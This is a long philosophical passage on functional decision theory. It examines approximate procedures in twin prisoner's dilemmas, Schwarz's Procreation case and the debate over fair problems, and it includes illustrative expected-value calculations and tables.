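Even ideal agents have trouble when their positions are unequal. Most real dilemmas offer the players different prizes, so the two procedures receive different inputs. Kollin proposes that each agent choose a policy for both positions, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2", as if she did not yet know which player she was. She could treat a difference in computing power the same way, but she would have to think it likely enough that she could have been the weaker agent, and she might again have to give up some accuracy.

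Lukas Finnveden suggested another solution, in which each agent acts as if she were choosing what the ideal theory recommends. Because the other player's approximation depends on that theory, she asks what would happen if the theory recommended each act. In the example, the other player would follow the recommendation 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth $2.70 and defecting $1.40, so she cooperates.

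Kollin is unsure whether such an agent would really influence the other player or only pretend to. If the other player does not reason this way, he defects, and the agent has cooperated for nothing. If he does reason this way, Kollin argues, the agent imagines herself as an ideal agent facing someone who wrongly believes that both players are ideal. She expects him to cooperate because of this mistake, so she defects. He reasons the same way about her, so both defect.

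This argument works only if an agent can exploit the other's mistake without supposing that he exploits hers. But Kollin describes both agents as going through the same thoughts for the same reasons. If they do, those thoughts are a shared procedure, and an agent who supposes that hers end in "defect" must suppose that his do too. Kollin could answer that no two real agents would have exactly the same thoughts. The disagreement would then be about how much two procedures can differ before they count as separate.

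He also does not promise that the conditional version will always produce cooperation. Two developers might give their programs slightly different starting principles and then let the programs improve themselves. By the time the programs met, their choices might correlate too weakly for either to cooperate. A program with little computing power might also fail to detect a correlation that was strong enough for cooperation.

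### What a close approximation could mean

Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent cooperates with a twin who runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin complains that they never explain why an approximation would be enough. The explanation would have to come from a theory of similarity, which they admit is missing.

The 2017 conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* infers that an accurate predictor must run an algorithm "very highly correlated" with the agent's. The published version instead assumes that the prediction depends in some way on the agent's algorithm. This is an improvement, because a high correlation would not distinguish a predictor that models the agent from one that tests her eye colour, but the published version does not specify when such a dependence exists.

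One of Levinstein and Soares's examples suggests that a prediction can depend on an agent's procedure even if the predictor knows nothing about how she thinks, but it does not show that a close approximation suffices. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he will come for her tomorrow, having already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. He may simply have looked up her location in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares hold that if she considers the book reliable, then in her view its contents depend on her procedure, and it lists "Damascus" because her procedure outputs "stay". But neither of Kollin's two approximators chooses as they do because of the other's output.

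Some critics of CDT argue that copies should still cooperate if there were small errors in copying, since their choices would still be strongly correlated. That correlation gives an EDT agent a good reason to cooperate, but an FDT agent needs to know what the errors changed. Rare slips in pressing the button weaken the dependence only slightly, and changes to code that the copy never uses in this dilemma don't affect the dependence at all. Kollin's argument applies only if the altered code affects how the copy chooses.

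### How finely to tell procedures apart

An FDT agent could accept Kollin's graph and still cooperate, because the other player might use the same approximation. Kollin agrees that this works in principle, but he thinks a match is too unlikely to matter, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference removes the dependence between the players' choices.

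In the twin dilemma, an agent does better on average by cooperating if the chance that both players use the same method is more than 0.1%. That chance depends on how popular each method is, as well as on how many methods there are. Suppose 5% of agents use a standard method and each of the others uses a method of her own. An agent who doesn't know which method she uses has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of sharing one with the other player, and she gains $1,500 on average by cooperating. If she knows that she uses the standard method, the chance is 5% and the average gain is $49,000.

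Kollin's claim is more plausible if methods differ in many small details. Suppose each detail has two equally likely settings, and each agent's designer picks independently. The table shows an agent's average gain or loss from cooperating, by the number of details that have to match. The figures for the smaller prizes are based on the assumption that players with other procedures cooperate half the time.

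| Details that must match | Chance that all match | Twin dilemma prizes | Prizes of $5, $3, $1 and $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $499,000 | $0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | $249,000 | −$0.63 |
| 5 | 3.1% | $30,250 | −$1.39 |
| 10 | 0.098% | −$23 | −$1.50 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | −$999 | −$1.50 |

Two programs might differ in 20 details, but only five of them could affect what the programs do in this dilemma. If all 20 have to match, Kollin is right that the probability is too low, even with a million dollars at stake. If only the five have to match, he is wrong about the twin dilemma but still right about the smaller prizes.

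Johannes Treutlein describes a comparable way to make cooperation vary smoothly with similarity. He imagines an oracle that takes any two algorithms and their situations and identifies which pairs of outputs are possible. Two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not, so the gradual change comes from the agent's uncertainty about the other's algorithm, the other's situation and perhaps the oracle's answers. Treutlein does not know how the oracle would work in general, and can imagine its answers implying that humans never correlate with anything.

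One way to decide whether two procedures are the same could be to compare their whole tables. This test ignores how a program gets its results, so two programs that sort names by different methods compute the same function if they always produce the same list. But two approximations count as different if they disagree in just one situation out of a million, even if neither agent will ever face it.

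Comparing only the two agents' choices in the present dilemma would be too lenient, because someone who tossed a coin would count as sharing the agent's procedure if he happened to choose as she did. It would also make whether they share a procedure depend on her choice. Bentham's Bulldog describes a puzzle of this kind, in which someone is psychologically identical to the agent until the dilemma begins, and then defects. If she defects too, they seem to run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should have defected. An FDT agent avoids the puzzle by estimating q before she compares her options, which requires looking at how the other player reaches his choice as well as what he chooses.

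One reader of Kollin's post thinks Kollin takes the rules for drawing these nodes too seriously. People add nodes for procedures to a causal model as a practical way to predict what will happen when they decide. Agents who care about different things may use different nodes, and the history of an agent's software does not determine them. On this view, an agent may use one node for whatever reasoning she and the other player share, even though their programs differ in detail. Similarly, a doctor's causal model may use a single variable for smoking, although no two patients smoke in exactly the same way.

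This reply removes Kollin's reason for thinking that the agents must have separate nodes, but it does not justify merging the nodes whenever that would favour cooperation. An agent who merges them is predicting that the other player's choice would have been different if hers had been, and she needs evidence for that. Otherwise someone could define an agent by her genes, treat identical twins as one agent and conclude that they should cooperate. The twins' genes would have been the same whatever either of them decided, so this definition does not show that either twin's choice depends on the other's.

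The players may also disagree about whether to merge the nodes. If one merges them and cooperates while the other keeps them separate and defects, the cooperator gets nothing. She therefore has to consider how the other player models the situation, which can differ between two approximations of the same theory.

### Agents who share one step

Two agents can share the reasoning that settles a choice without sharing much else. For example, two people choosing between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone may both decide by the same short calculation of the payoffs, even though they would never draw the same picture if asked to draw one.

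Whether sharing part of a procedure is enough depends on where that part comes. Suppose Ruth and Owen play a prisoner's dilemma with prizes of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Ruth calculates the prizes exactly from a long contract, while Owen estimates them from a sample of its clauses. Both round the results to whole dollars and pass them to the same final step, which chooses an act. Owen's estimates are right 90% of the time. When they are wrong, his final step receives different inputs from hers, and he cooperates half the time.

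The final step determines what Ruth does, so she can intervene on its output for these prizes. This changes her own act and, with 90% probability, Owen's. Her outputs are worth:

Cooperate: 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1.50 = $2.85

Defect: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20

She cooperates, although her procedure shares only one step with Owen's. She would cooperate as long as his estimates were wrong less than about 57% of the time.

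The final step also requires an estimate of how likely the players are to share that step. Ruth's estimate might be 90% and Owen's 80%, but this difference does no harm if the step only checks whether the estimate is above the threshold of about 43%. If Owen's estimate is 30%, the step leads him to defect, and Ruth was wrong to think that he would probably choose as she did.

Suppose they share the first step instead, and that step produces a recommendation. Ruth and Owen then review it in their own ways, and each follows it 90% of the time. The figures are the same as in the earlier example, with the shared step in place of the ideal theory. Ruth can expect $2.89 if the recommendation is to cooperate and $1.29 if it is to defect, so the recommendation should be to cooperate.

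But Ruth still has to complete her review, and its output determines what she does. Owen reviews the recommendation separately, so he will cooperate 90% of the time whatever she concludes. She expects $2.70 from following the recommendation and $4.60 from overriding it, so she overrides it and defects. She cannot avoid this by intervening on the first step instead, because FDT requires her to intervene on the output of her whole procedure.

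The result changes if Owen's review includes the same argument for overriding. Ruth must then suppose that if she accepts the argument, he does too. They each get $1 if both override the recommendation and $3 if both follow it, so she follows it. A shared first step can therefore support cooperation if the agents carry out its recommendation without reconsidering, or if they also use the same reasoning to reconsider it.

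When fewer people use that later reasoning, an agent's choice is connected to fewer other people's choices. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski makes a similar point about voting. If an unusual argument from decision theory would change how someone votes, very few other voters reason as she does, so she should mostly act as if she controlled only her own vote.

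## A child deciding whether to have children, as the father once did

A father and his child may also share a procedure, but his choice can determine whether the child exists to make hers. Schwarz uses such a pair to argue against FDT in a case called Procreation, where an agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She values existing so highly that she prefers a miserable life to never having existed, though she would prefer a good life to either.

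If FDT recommends not having children, there is a significant probability that her father had none and that she does not exist. She would therefore be better off if FDT recommended having children, so Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have them. A CDT agent in her position holds her father's choice fixed, because he has already had a child and she cannot change that. She therefore has no children and lives well.

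Schwarz chose this case to separate FDT from a more modest idea he accepts, that someone designing an agent might consider how others will respond to its dispositions. Blackmailers, for example, may avoid people who would refuse to pay. But a child's disposition has no effect on what her father did before she was born. FDT still takes his choice into account, because the agent supposes that FDT itself had a different output, which changes what all its followers do, including her father. Procreation is therefore closer to the twin dilemma than to blackmail, except that one twin chose a generation earlier and the other can see the result.

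### How likely the shared procedure must be

Schwarz gives no figures, so the following ones are illustrative and do not come from the published debate. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to the agent, a miserable life 40 and a good life 100. Let s be the probability, before she takes her own existence into account, that her father's choice came from the same procedure as hers, run on the same relevant inputs. It does the work that q did in the prisoner's dilemma. Let e be the chance that he would have had a child if his choice came from something else. If she exists whenever he has a child, and only then, her two outputs are worth:

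Procreate: 40s + 40(1 − s)e

Refrain: 100(1 − s)e

The second line has no term for a shared procedure, because in that case the output "refrain" applies to her father too, and she is never born. Subtracting one line from the other shows that procreating is better if

40s > 60(1 − s)e

The left side is the value of the miserable life she gains if her father shares her procedure. The right side is what she loses by making herself miserable when he would have had a child anyway. The table shows the threshold for several values of e, and the value of each of the two outputs if s is 50%.

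| Chance of a child otherwise (e) | Lowest s for procreating | Procreate, if s is 50% | Refrain, if s is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 43% | 30 | 25 |
| 10% | 13% | 22 | 5 |
| 0% | Any s above zero | 20 | 0 |

The threshold falls as e falls, because an agent who would probably not have existed otherwise has less to lose. Schwarz's description does not settle how high e is. If her father followed CDT and expected children to make him miserable, he would not have had any, so doubt about whether he followed FDT or CDT is no reason to think e is high. It is high only if he probably had a child for some other reason, such as expecting to enjoy it, or by accident.

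The threshold also depends on how bad the miserable life is. If e is 1 and a miserable life is worth 90, she should procreate whenever s is above 10%. If such a life is worth only 10, she should procreate only if s is above 90%. If it is worse than never existing, she should refrain whatever s is.

The recommendation stays the same even if any child her father had would probably not have been her, since a slightly different moment of conception would have produced someone else. If any child of his has the same small chance of being her, both lines shrink in the same proportion.

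In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn uses different figures for this case. A life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them is worth $100,000, and there is a 99% chance that the father chose as the agent does, which corresponds to an s of 98% and an e of 50%. Procreating then has an expected value of $99,000, and refraining has one of $10,000. But Schwarz's "reason to believe" could mean a probability far below 99%. With Heighn's payoffs, procreating is better only if the chance of a match is above about 91%. An FDT agent who was only 85% sure of a match would refrain, and so would avoid the misery that Schwarz expects FDT to bring her.

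### Treating one's own existence as settled

The calculation gives weight to possibilities in which the agent does not exist, although she does. Her father had a child in every possibility in which she exists. If she counts only those possibilities, procreating is worth 40 and refraining 100, so she refrains whether s is 10% or 99%.

If s is exactly 1 and she still lets her father's choice vary with hers, she has no consistent way to evaluate refraining, because it would mean that he refrained too, which contradicts her existence. A CDT agent avoids this problem because she holds her father's choice fixed when she imagines refraining, and she refrains even if s is 1.

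FDT's verdict in Procreation therefore requires two assumptions, and an agent can accept either without the other. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate them by sorting six theories according to whether the agent conditions on what she has observed, and whether she compares her options using evidence, physical causes or logical dependence. They compare the six theories on the twin dilemma and on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The last column of the table extends their comparison to Procreation, assuming that s is above the threshold but below 1.

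| Theory | Twin dilemma | Two full transparent boxes | Procreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Cooperate | Take both | Refrain |
| CDT | Defect | Take both | Refrain |
| FDT with updating | Cooperate | Take both | Refrain |
| EDT without updating | Cooperate | Take one | Procreate |
| CDT without updating | Defect | Take one | Refrain |
| FDT | Cooperate | Take one | Procreate |

Only the two theories that recommend both cooperating with a twin and leaving the visible $1,000 also recommend procreating. CDT without updating is the version closest to what Schwarz's engineer would want. Its followers take only one transparent box because the predictor bases his forecast on their policy, so their policy affects what is in the box. In Procreation they choose not to have children, because a child's policy did not affect what her father did. Someone can also consistently accept FDT's treatment of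 twins and reject its advice here if she conditions on what she observes.

EDT without updating agrees with FDT in the table, but the two sometimes differ. A child who follows EDT needs only the probability that the father's choice matches their own, so they also count matches caused by an inherited temperament. An FDT agent counts the temperament only as part of e. With the illustrative payoffs, the EDT child procreates if the father's choice matches theirs more than 5/7 of the time (about 71%), whichever choice they make.

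An agent following FDT has to suppose more in Procreation than in the transparent-box problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the transparent-box problem, an agent who sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes supposes that the box would probably have been empty. Her act would then have been controlled by a different node, the one for what her procedure outputs when she sees an empty box. In Procreation, no other node would control her act. If she supposes that her procedure outputs "refrain", she must suppose that she observes nothing and does nothing, and must still assign that outcome a value.

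That value matters. If never existing is worth N instead of 0, procreating is better if

(40 − N)s > 60(1 − s)e

With an N of 20 and an e of 1, she should have children only if s is above 75%. If N is 40 or more, she should always refrain. Schwarz rules out this case by saying that she values even a miserable existence, but many people might not prefer that to never having existed. Someone could dread dying and still not mind never having been born.

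### An earlier case about existence

That distinction comes from *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong post by HonoreDB about a similar problem. Two boxes hold $100 each, and a person may take both or only Box B. A trustworthy being tells her that the god Prometheus created only the human embryos he guessed would grow up to take just Box B, and that he was very good at foreseeing how they would turn out. An FDT agent who values her existence at $1,000,000 takes only Box B as long as Prometheus is even slightly more accurate than chance, because she gives up only $100.

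One reader, ArisKatsaris, replaced the prizes with a choice between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and supposed that Prometheus created only people he expected to choose mutilation. ArisKatsaris would take the money. Prometheus may be right about 9,999 people in every 10,000, but ArisKatsaris already knows which kind of person he is, and he cares about his own case. This is the argument from settled existence. The size of the sacrifice also matters, because an FDT agent would take the money too if she thought a mutilated life worse than never existing.

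Another reader made the argument using parents. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of choosing as her parents did, and exists only because they took one box. Before she takes her existence into account, her own choice is good evidence about theirs. Once she does, the probability that they took one box is 1, and she can choose differently without losing anything. Someone replied that the same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. That is correct, and the two sides disagree here, as in the Bomb problem, about whether to condition on what the agent sees.

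### What existing shows about the father

Schwarz remarks in passing that the agent's existence slightly confirms that her father followed FDT, because FDT recommends procreating and she knows that he procreated. Suppose s and e are both 50%. Her father was certain to have a child if he shared her procedure, and had an even chance of having one otherwise. The probability that she exists is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Given that she exists, the probability that he shared her procedure is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds.

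Her existence is stronger evidence of a shared procedure if her father was unlikely to have a child without one. If e is 10%, her existence raises the probability of a shared procedure from 50% to 91%. If e is 100%, the probability stays at 50%, because her father would have had a child either way.

She can use two-thirds in her calculation instead of one half, as long as she also updates e. Given that she exists, a father who did not share her procedure must have had a child for some other reason, so e becomes 1. Procreating is then worth 40, and refraining is worth one-third of 100, or about 33. These are the earlier values of 30 and 25, each divided by 75%, so their ratio is the same. Learning that she exists therefore changes the recommendation only if she keeps her father's choice fixed while she imagines refraining, rather than supposing that he would have chosen differently if her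 procedure had given a different output.

To update this way, she must already know what FDT recommends, which is a drawback. Suppose she expects her procedure to output "refrain". Her existence then proves that her father did not share her procedure, since he would have refrained too. She lowers s to zero and refrains, because her output no longer affects whether she was born. If she expects to procreate, she raises s to two-thirds because she exists, and she procreates, so either expectation turns out to be correct. An agent avoids this if she uses the probabilities she had before taking her existence into account, because s and e are then the same for both outputs. She compares 30 with 25 and procreates.

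### Whether the father faced the same choice

In a 2022 comment on Schwarz's post, a reader named James argued that the situation is impossible. The child has a reason to procreate because otherwise she might not exist. Her father had no such reason, because his existence did not depend on his choice in the way that hers does. If he had followed FDT, he would have seen only that children would make him miserable, and he would not have had any. His decision must therefore have differed from hers in some way, and James thinks that any such difference would remove the link between the two choices.

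James is right that both choices must come from the same inputs. The father must have followed FDT, expected children to make him miserable, and had reason to believe that his own father had faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent without that last belief would refrain from having children, just as an FDT agent without a twin defects in a prisoner's dilemma.

Schwarz replied that James had misread the case. The agent has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, but Schwarz never said that her father did. He added that CDT and EDT handle the situation without paradox, and that he would accept correction if someone showed him how to apply FDT to it properly.

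It is possible to see roughly what such an application would look like by splitting s into two parts. Suppose the agent thinks it 80% likely that her father followed FDT. If he did, let r be the probability that he had the same kind of evidence about his own father as she has about him. If he followed FDT without that evidence, he refrained. If he did not follow FDT, suppose he had a child half the time. The probability that he shared both her procedure and her inputs is then 0.8r. The only other way for her to exist is to have a father who did not follow FDT and had a child, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Procreating is better if

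40 × 0.8r > 60 × 0.1

which holds when r is above about 19%. Below that, FDT agrees with CDT, even though the agent is still 80% sure that her father followed FDT.

James's objection concerns the extreme case in which r is zero and the father certainly followed FDT. Unless he made a mistake, he then refrained from procreating, so the agent does not exist and the story is impossible. But if r is even slightly above zero and she is certain that he followed FDT, she should procreate, because she can exist only if he had the same evidence as she does and their procedure outputs "procreate". Schwarz's case can therefore arise, but her evidence must include something about her grandfather, which Schwarz's description leaves out.

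Real families would rarely meet these conditions. Several readers of *You're in Newcomb's Box* made this point about evolution, which HonoreDB had put in Prometheus's place. HonoreDB suggested that if taking one box is right in Newcomb's problem, a person exists "because you're going to have lots of children", and so has some reason to have as many descendants as possible. HonoreDB asked readers to refute this conclusion. One replied that evolution does not model anyone or make any calculation like hers, although she might be in a Newcomb-like situation with her parents if they decided in a similar way whether to have her. Another compared the problem to the smoking lesion, with her genes in place of the lesion.

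HonoreDB thought that a more abstract description could restore the link, since people have always been able to reason themselves out of having children. But people can think about the same subject without following the same procedure, and probably few of her ancestors considered the same argument. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her father reasoned the same way, and a 90% chance that he would have had a child otherwise. Having a child is then worth about 53 less than not having one, a difference of more than half the value of a good life.

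### The regress through the ancestors

If the father needed the same evidence as his child, so did the grandfather, and so on. A reader called artifax raised this problem in the comments on Schwarz's post in January 2019. The agent procreates because her father would not have had her if their shared procedure had output "refrain", and each earlier generation procreated for the same reason. But the first ancestor in the line had no father who faced this choice. He had no reason to make himself miserable, so he had no children and none of his descendants exist. artifax concluded that the assumptions contradict each other and that no FDT agent can be in this situation.

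The argument also assumes that everybody in the line follows FDT without error. artifax said the argument was about the deterministic version, in which the father is certain to choose as the child does. Schwarz replied that all his examples were meant to be non-deterministic in that sense, so nothing about them is impossible. An ancestor who loved children, or who had one by accident, could have started the line. The agent needs only a reasonable belief that her father shared her procedure, not a guarantee that all her ancestors did.

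artifax had anticipated this answer and thought that FDT would still do better than CDT, because procreating makes the agent less likely never to have existed. That is true whenever s is above zero, but it does not show that procreating is worth the misery. Under FDT itself, she should accept a lower chance of existing if s is below the threshold.

The other assumption is that the first ancestor could tell that he was the first. Suppose instead that everyone in the line has the same evidence, so each has reason to believe that the previous generation faced the choice and followed FDT. This belief is false for the first member, but he cannot know that. An agent who can't tell her place in the line is then choosing for every place at once. If she is the first, she exists whatever her procedure outputs, but if she comes later, she exists only if it outputs "procreate".

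If she might occupy any of three places in the family line, and thinks each equally likely, procreating is worth 40 wherever she is. Refraining is worth 100 in the first place and nothing in the other two, which averages about 33, so she procreates. With only two places, refraining would average 50, and she would refrain. Both results follow from the earlier formula with e = 1, where s is 2/3 for three places and 1/2 for two. The regress ends without a contradiction because the first member procreates due to a mistaken belief about his father.

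If the members of the line know their places, the argument for procreating fails, much as artifax describes. The first has no reason to procreate. The second knows that her father was first and therefore chose on different inputs from hers, so she treats his choice as fixed. The third does the same, because her father knew that he was second. Comparing whole policies does not help if each cares only about her own life, because the best policy for the third member is for the first two to procreate and for her to refrain. FDT therefore recommends procreating only to an agent who suspects that her father reasoned as she does but cannot work out where that reasoning began.

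### The agent as a procedure with several instances

It may still seem strange for an agent to make a choice that would help bring her into existence. Some writers on decision theory answer that the agent is better understood as a procedure than as one of the people who carry it out. The procedure's output determines what those people do, and it can also determine which of them exist.

For example, suppose there are five rooms, numbered 1 to 5. Each room will contain a copy of a certain program if and only if the program would write a number there that is within 1 of the room's number. The program would write the same number in every room. If that number is 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 contain copies. If it is 6, only room 5 does, and if it is 7, none do. The number of copies depends on what the program would write, even though no copy causes itself to exist by writing a number.

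Heighn applies this view to a variant called Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever decision procedure the child does. A reader had objected that the child already exists, so her choice cannot affect whether she exists. Heighn answered that her procedure runs at least once, in her father, and possibly a second time, in her. If it outputs "procreate", the father has a child, who then runs the procedure and procreates too. If it outputs "refrain", the father has no child, and the second run never happens. On this view, the question "Should I procreate?" is slightly misleading, because the child who would ask it may never exist. If we assume that the child exists and must choose as her father did, then she will procreate and has nothing left to decide.

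This reply explains how the procedure's output can affect whether the child exists without influencing the past, since there is always at least one instance, the father, to carry out the choice. The reply does not show that the child should procreate, because it leaves open whose lives the procedure should value. The reader who raised the objection suggested that the real uncertainty is about how many branches, or ways the world might have gone, contain the agent. Whether to care about that number is arguably a matter of preference, and if so, no decision theory can settle it.

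If father and child certainly share a procedure, what it should output depends on whose payoffs it maximizes. Take the payoffs from the earlier calculation. If the procedure maximizes only the child's payoff, procreating is worth 40 and refraining nothing, so it should output "procreate". If it maximizes only the father's, refraining is worth 100 and procreating 40, so it should output "refrain". If it maximizes the sum of the two, it should also output "refrain", because procreating yields two miserable lives, worth 80 in total, and refraining yields one good life, worth 100. Adding a grandchild who faces the same choice would change the output back to "procreate", because procreating would then yield three miserable lives, worth 120. A procedure that maximized the average value of the lives lived, instead of the total, would output "refrain" for any number of generations.

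## Whether the parent and child case is a fair test of functional decision theory

Schwarz presents Procreation as a case in which FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. How strongly this counts against FDT depends on whether the case treats the two theories equally, and on which lives the comparison should include.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT does not do best in every problem, because someone can design a problem to defeat any theory. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. They also imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These followers would usually choose badly, but they would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

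Proponents of FDT claim that it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the outcome depends on how many boxes the predictor expects her to take, not on why she would take them. A problem in which the predictor scanned her brain and punished her for following CDT would be unfair.

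Schwarz objects that this definition is not neutral, because it does not specify what kind of dependence counts. If an outcome can depend on an act merely because the act is evidence for it, EDT will often do better than FDT. Followers of CDT can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard by which FDT always does best in fair problems.

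### A game that punishes copies

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a further difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, but CDT and EDT agents might win. For example, suppose each player presses a red or a blue button and receives $100 if Fiona's copy presses the other one. If Fiona presses red, so does her copy, and she gets nothing. A CDT agent who can work out that the copy presses red will press blue and get $100.

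The rules of this game mention only which button a player presses, so it seems to meet the definition of a fair problem, yet it seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a different game, where players must act differently from a copy of the CDT agent. But they do not know how to find a matching game for every problem, or whether one always exists. They would like a simple formal test of fairness so that their claim could be checked more systematically.

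Skalse (2021) gives a general method for constructing a problem case for any decision theory, which could suggest that every theory does worse than some rival in some case. One response is to compare theories only on equivalent problems. Skalse offers an account of equivalence that would defeat the argument, but notes that the account would also affect how theories compare in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

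The choice of account matters there. If two problems are equivalent only when the boxes have the same contents, an agent with a full box and an agent with an empty one face different problems, so the first agent's million is no evidence that she follows a better theory. If problems are equivalent when the same predictor fills the boxes by the same rule, the two agents face the same problem, and the million is evidence for her theory.

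### Giving the father the child's own theory

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn raises a similar objection to Schwarz's Procreation case. The father follows FDT whatever theory his child follows, so the child's procedure affects whether she exists only if she follows FDT too. Heighn argues that the FDT child and the CDT child therefore face different problems, and that comparing their results is like faulting CDT because EDT agents earn more in Newcomb's problem than CDT agents do in Parfit's hitchhiker.

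Heighn adds that the father could just as easily be a CDT agent, and that FDT children would then refrain and live happily, while CDT children would almost certainly not exist. This reversal doesn't work as described, because a father who follows CDT refrains whichever theory his child would follow, so neither kind of child exists. If he has a child by accident, she refrains under either theory and lives well. The CDT child does worse only if Heighn lets the father's choice vary with her choice but not with the FDT child's.

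The theories face more equal conditions in Procreation*, where the father follows the child's decision procedure. With Heighn's figures, an FDT agent's expected payoff is $99,000 and a CDT agent's is $10,000, because the CDT agent has a 1% chance of existing.

The same change works for the button game. If players must act differently from a copy of themselves, rather than from a copy of Fiona, a deterministic agent loses no matter which theory she follows. So replacing a named theory with "the player's own" may be a reasonable way to make some unfair problems fair.

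However, this change also guarantees that no theory can score higher than FDT in Procreation*. Heighn scores each theory by letting the father's choice vary with the child's and counting the possibility that she does not exist, and an FDT agent maximizes exactly that score. Someone who already accepts this scoring will conclude that CDT fails, but Procreation* gives a CDT agent no new reason to accept that scoring.

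Procreation also differs from the button game in a way that favours Schwarz. Fiona has no winning move in the button game, because her copy always presses the same button. But an FDT child who already exists could choose not to procreate and live as well as a CDT child, so she is miserable only because she follows FDT.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

The blogger omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that FDT followers could do better by following CDT and remaining childless. Heighn responded that following CDT was not an option, since the child chooses whether to procreate, not which theory to follow. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid maintained that people who take CDT's advice "objectively do better" because they are not miserable.

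Much of the disagreement between Heighn and omnizoid concerns a case like that of Prometheus and self-mutilation, in which a creator makes only people who he predicts will cut off their own legs once they exist. Heighn says these people should do it, because their decision procedure also runs in the creator's head. Omnizoid says the act is irrational because they already exist, even if it was good to have the disposition.

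To show that rational people sometimes do worse, omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to every follower of CDT or EDT, gangs who beat up followers of FDT, and a demon who tortures only very rational people. These examples show that success does not prove rationality. But the demons and gangs reward or punish people for their theory or their rationality, regardless of what those people do, so the examples do not show that success is irrelevant in fair problems.

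They also weaken omnizoid's own argument. If rational people can end up worse off, FDT children's misery does not show that they are irrational. To use their misery against FDT, omnizoid must add that success counts when an agent's situation is already fixed. This view is coherent, but it is also the assumption that leads a CDT agent to refrain.

A reader asked omnizoid to explain the dispute without using the word "rational". Another reader suggested that CDT is about which act is most useful in a given situation, while FDT is about something closer to which decision method is most useful in general, and what that method would recommend. If so, both theories could be right about their own questions, and the remaining dispute would be over which to follow when they conflict.

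A third reader suggested replacing Procreation with Parfit's hitchhiker, starting after the agent has reached the city. That story doesn't specify that anyone follows FDT, so Heighn's objection would not apply, but an agent who pays still loses $1,000 for nothing. omnizoid accepted that the argument could be made this way, but pointed out that the hitchhiker had an earlier opportunity to act, while a child had none before she was born.

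### Which lives to count

Schwarz says we can judge agents by how well they do in the problems they face, or we can also consider which problems they are likely to face. For example, FDT agents do worse than CDT agents once a blackmailer has threatened them, but they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks comparing results over a wide range of problems, however they came about, is a somewhat better test, but admits that he cannot prove this.

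Which theory does better in the parent and child case depends on the measure used. As before, a miserable life counts as 40, a good life as 100 and never existing as 0. Each parent who procreates has one child. Except in the first row of the table, everyone in a family follows the same theory, so the FDT family continues and the CDT family ends with its first member.

| What the comparison counts | FDT | CDT |
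|---|---|---|
| Child's life, if the father follows FDT in both cases | 40 | 100 |
| Child's life, if the father follows the child's theory | 40 | 0 |
| Total over two generations | 80 | 100 |
| Total over three generations | 120 | 100 |
| Total over ten generations | 400 | 100 |
| Average of the lives lived | 40 | 100 |

With these payoffs, the FDT family has the larger total from the third generation on. If a miserable life were worth 10, the FDT family would need eleven generations to overtake the CDT family, and if such a life were worth 90, two.

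Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. He is right if the father follows FDT in both cases, because CDT children are then born just as often as FDT children and have better lives. But the CDT child benefits from a theory she does not follow, since her father lived miserably so that she could exist and she does not do the same for anyone else. Their two lives are worth 140 in total, more than those of two FDT followers or one childless CDT follower, but she has no children to continue the family.

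A survey of living people would also make CDT look better, even in Procreation*. Suppose there are 10,000 possible children of each kind. With Heighn's figures, about 9,900 FDT children would exist, with lives worth $100,000 each, and about 100 CDT children, with lives worth $1,000,000 each. The living CDT children would be ten times better off than the living FDT children. But if the survey also counted the possible children who never existed, at zero each, the FDT children would be almost ten times better off on average.

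### Whether any measure is neutral

One way to try to settle the matter is to write each problem as a computer program. James, a commenter on Schwarz's post, compares thought experiments to the tests that programmers run on their code. A decision theory takes a problem and outputs a strategy, and the problem takes the strategy and outputs a score. A theory passes if no other strategy would have scored higher. James claims that FDT passes every test and that other theories don't.

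Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. In Procreation, a programmer could apply the strategy only to the child and leave the father's choice fixed. "Refrain" would then score 100 and "procreate" 40. If the programmer applied the strategy to the father too, "refrain" would score 0. The programmer has to make this choice explicitly to write the program, but writing it gives no reason to prefer either option.

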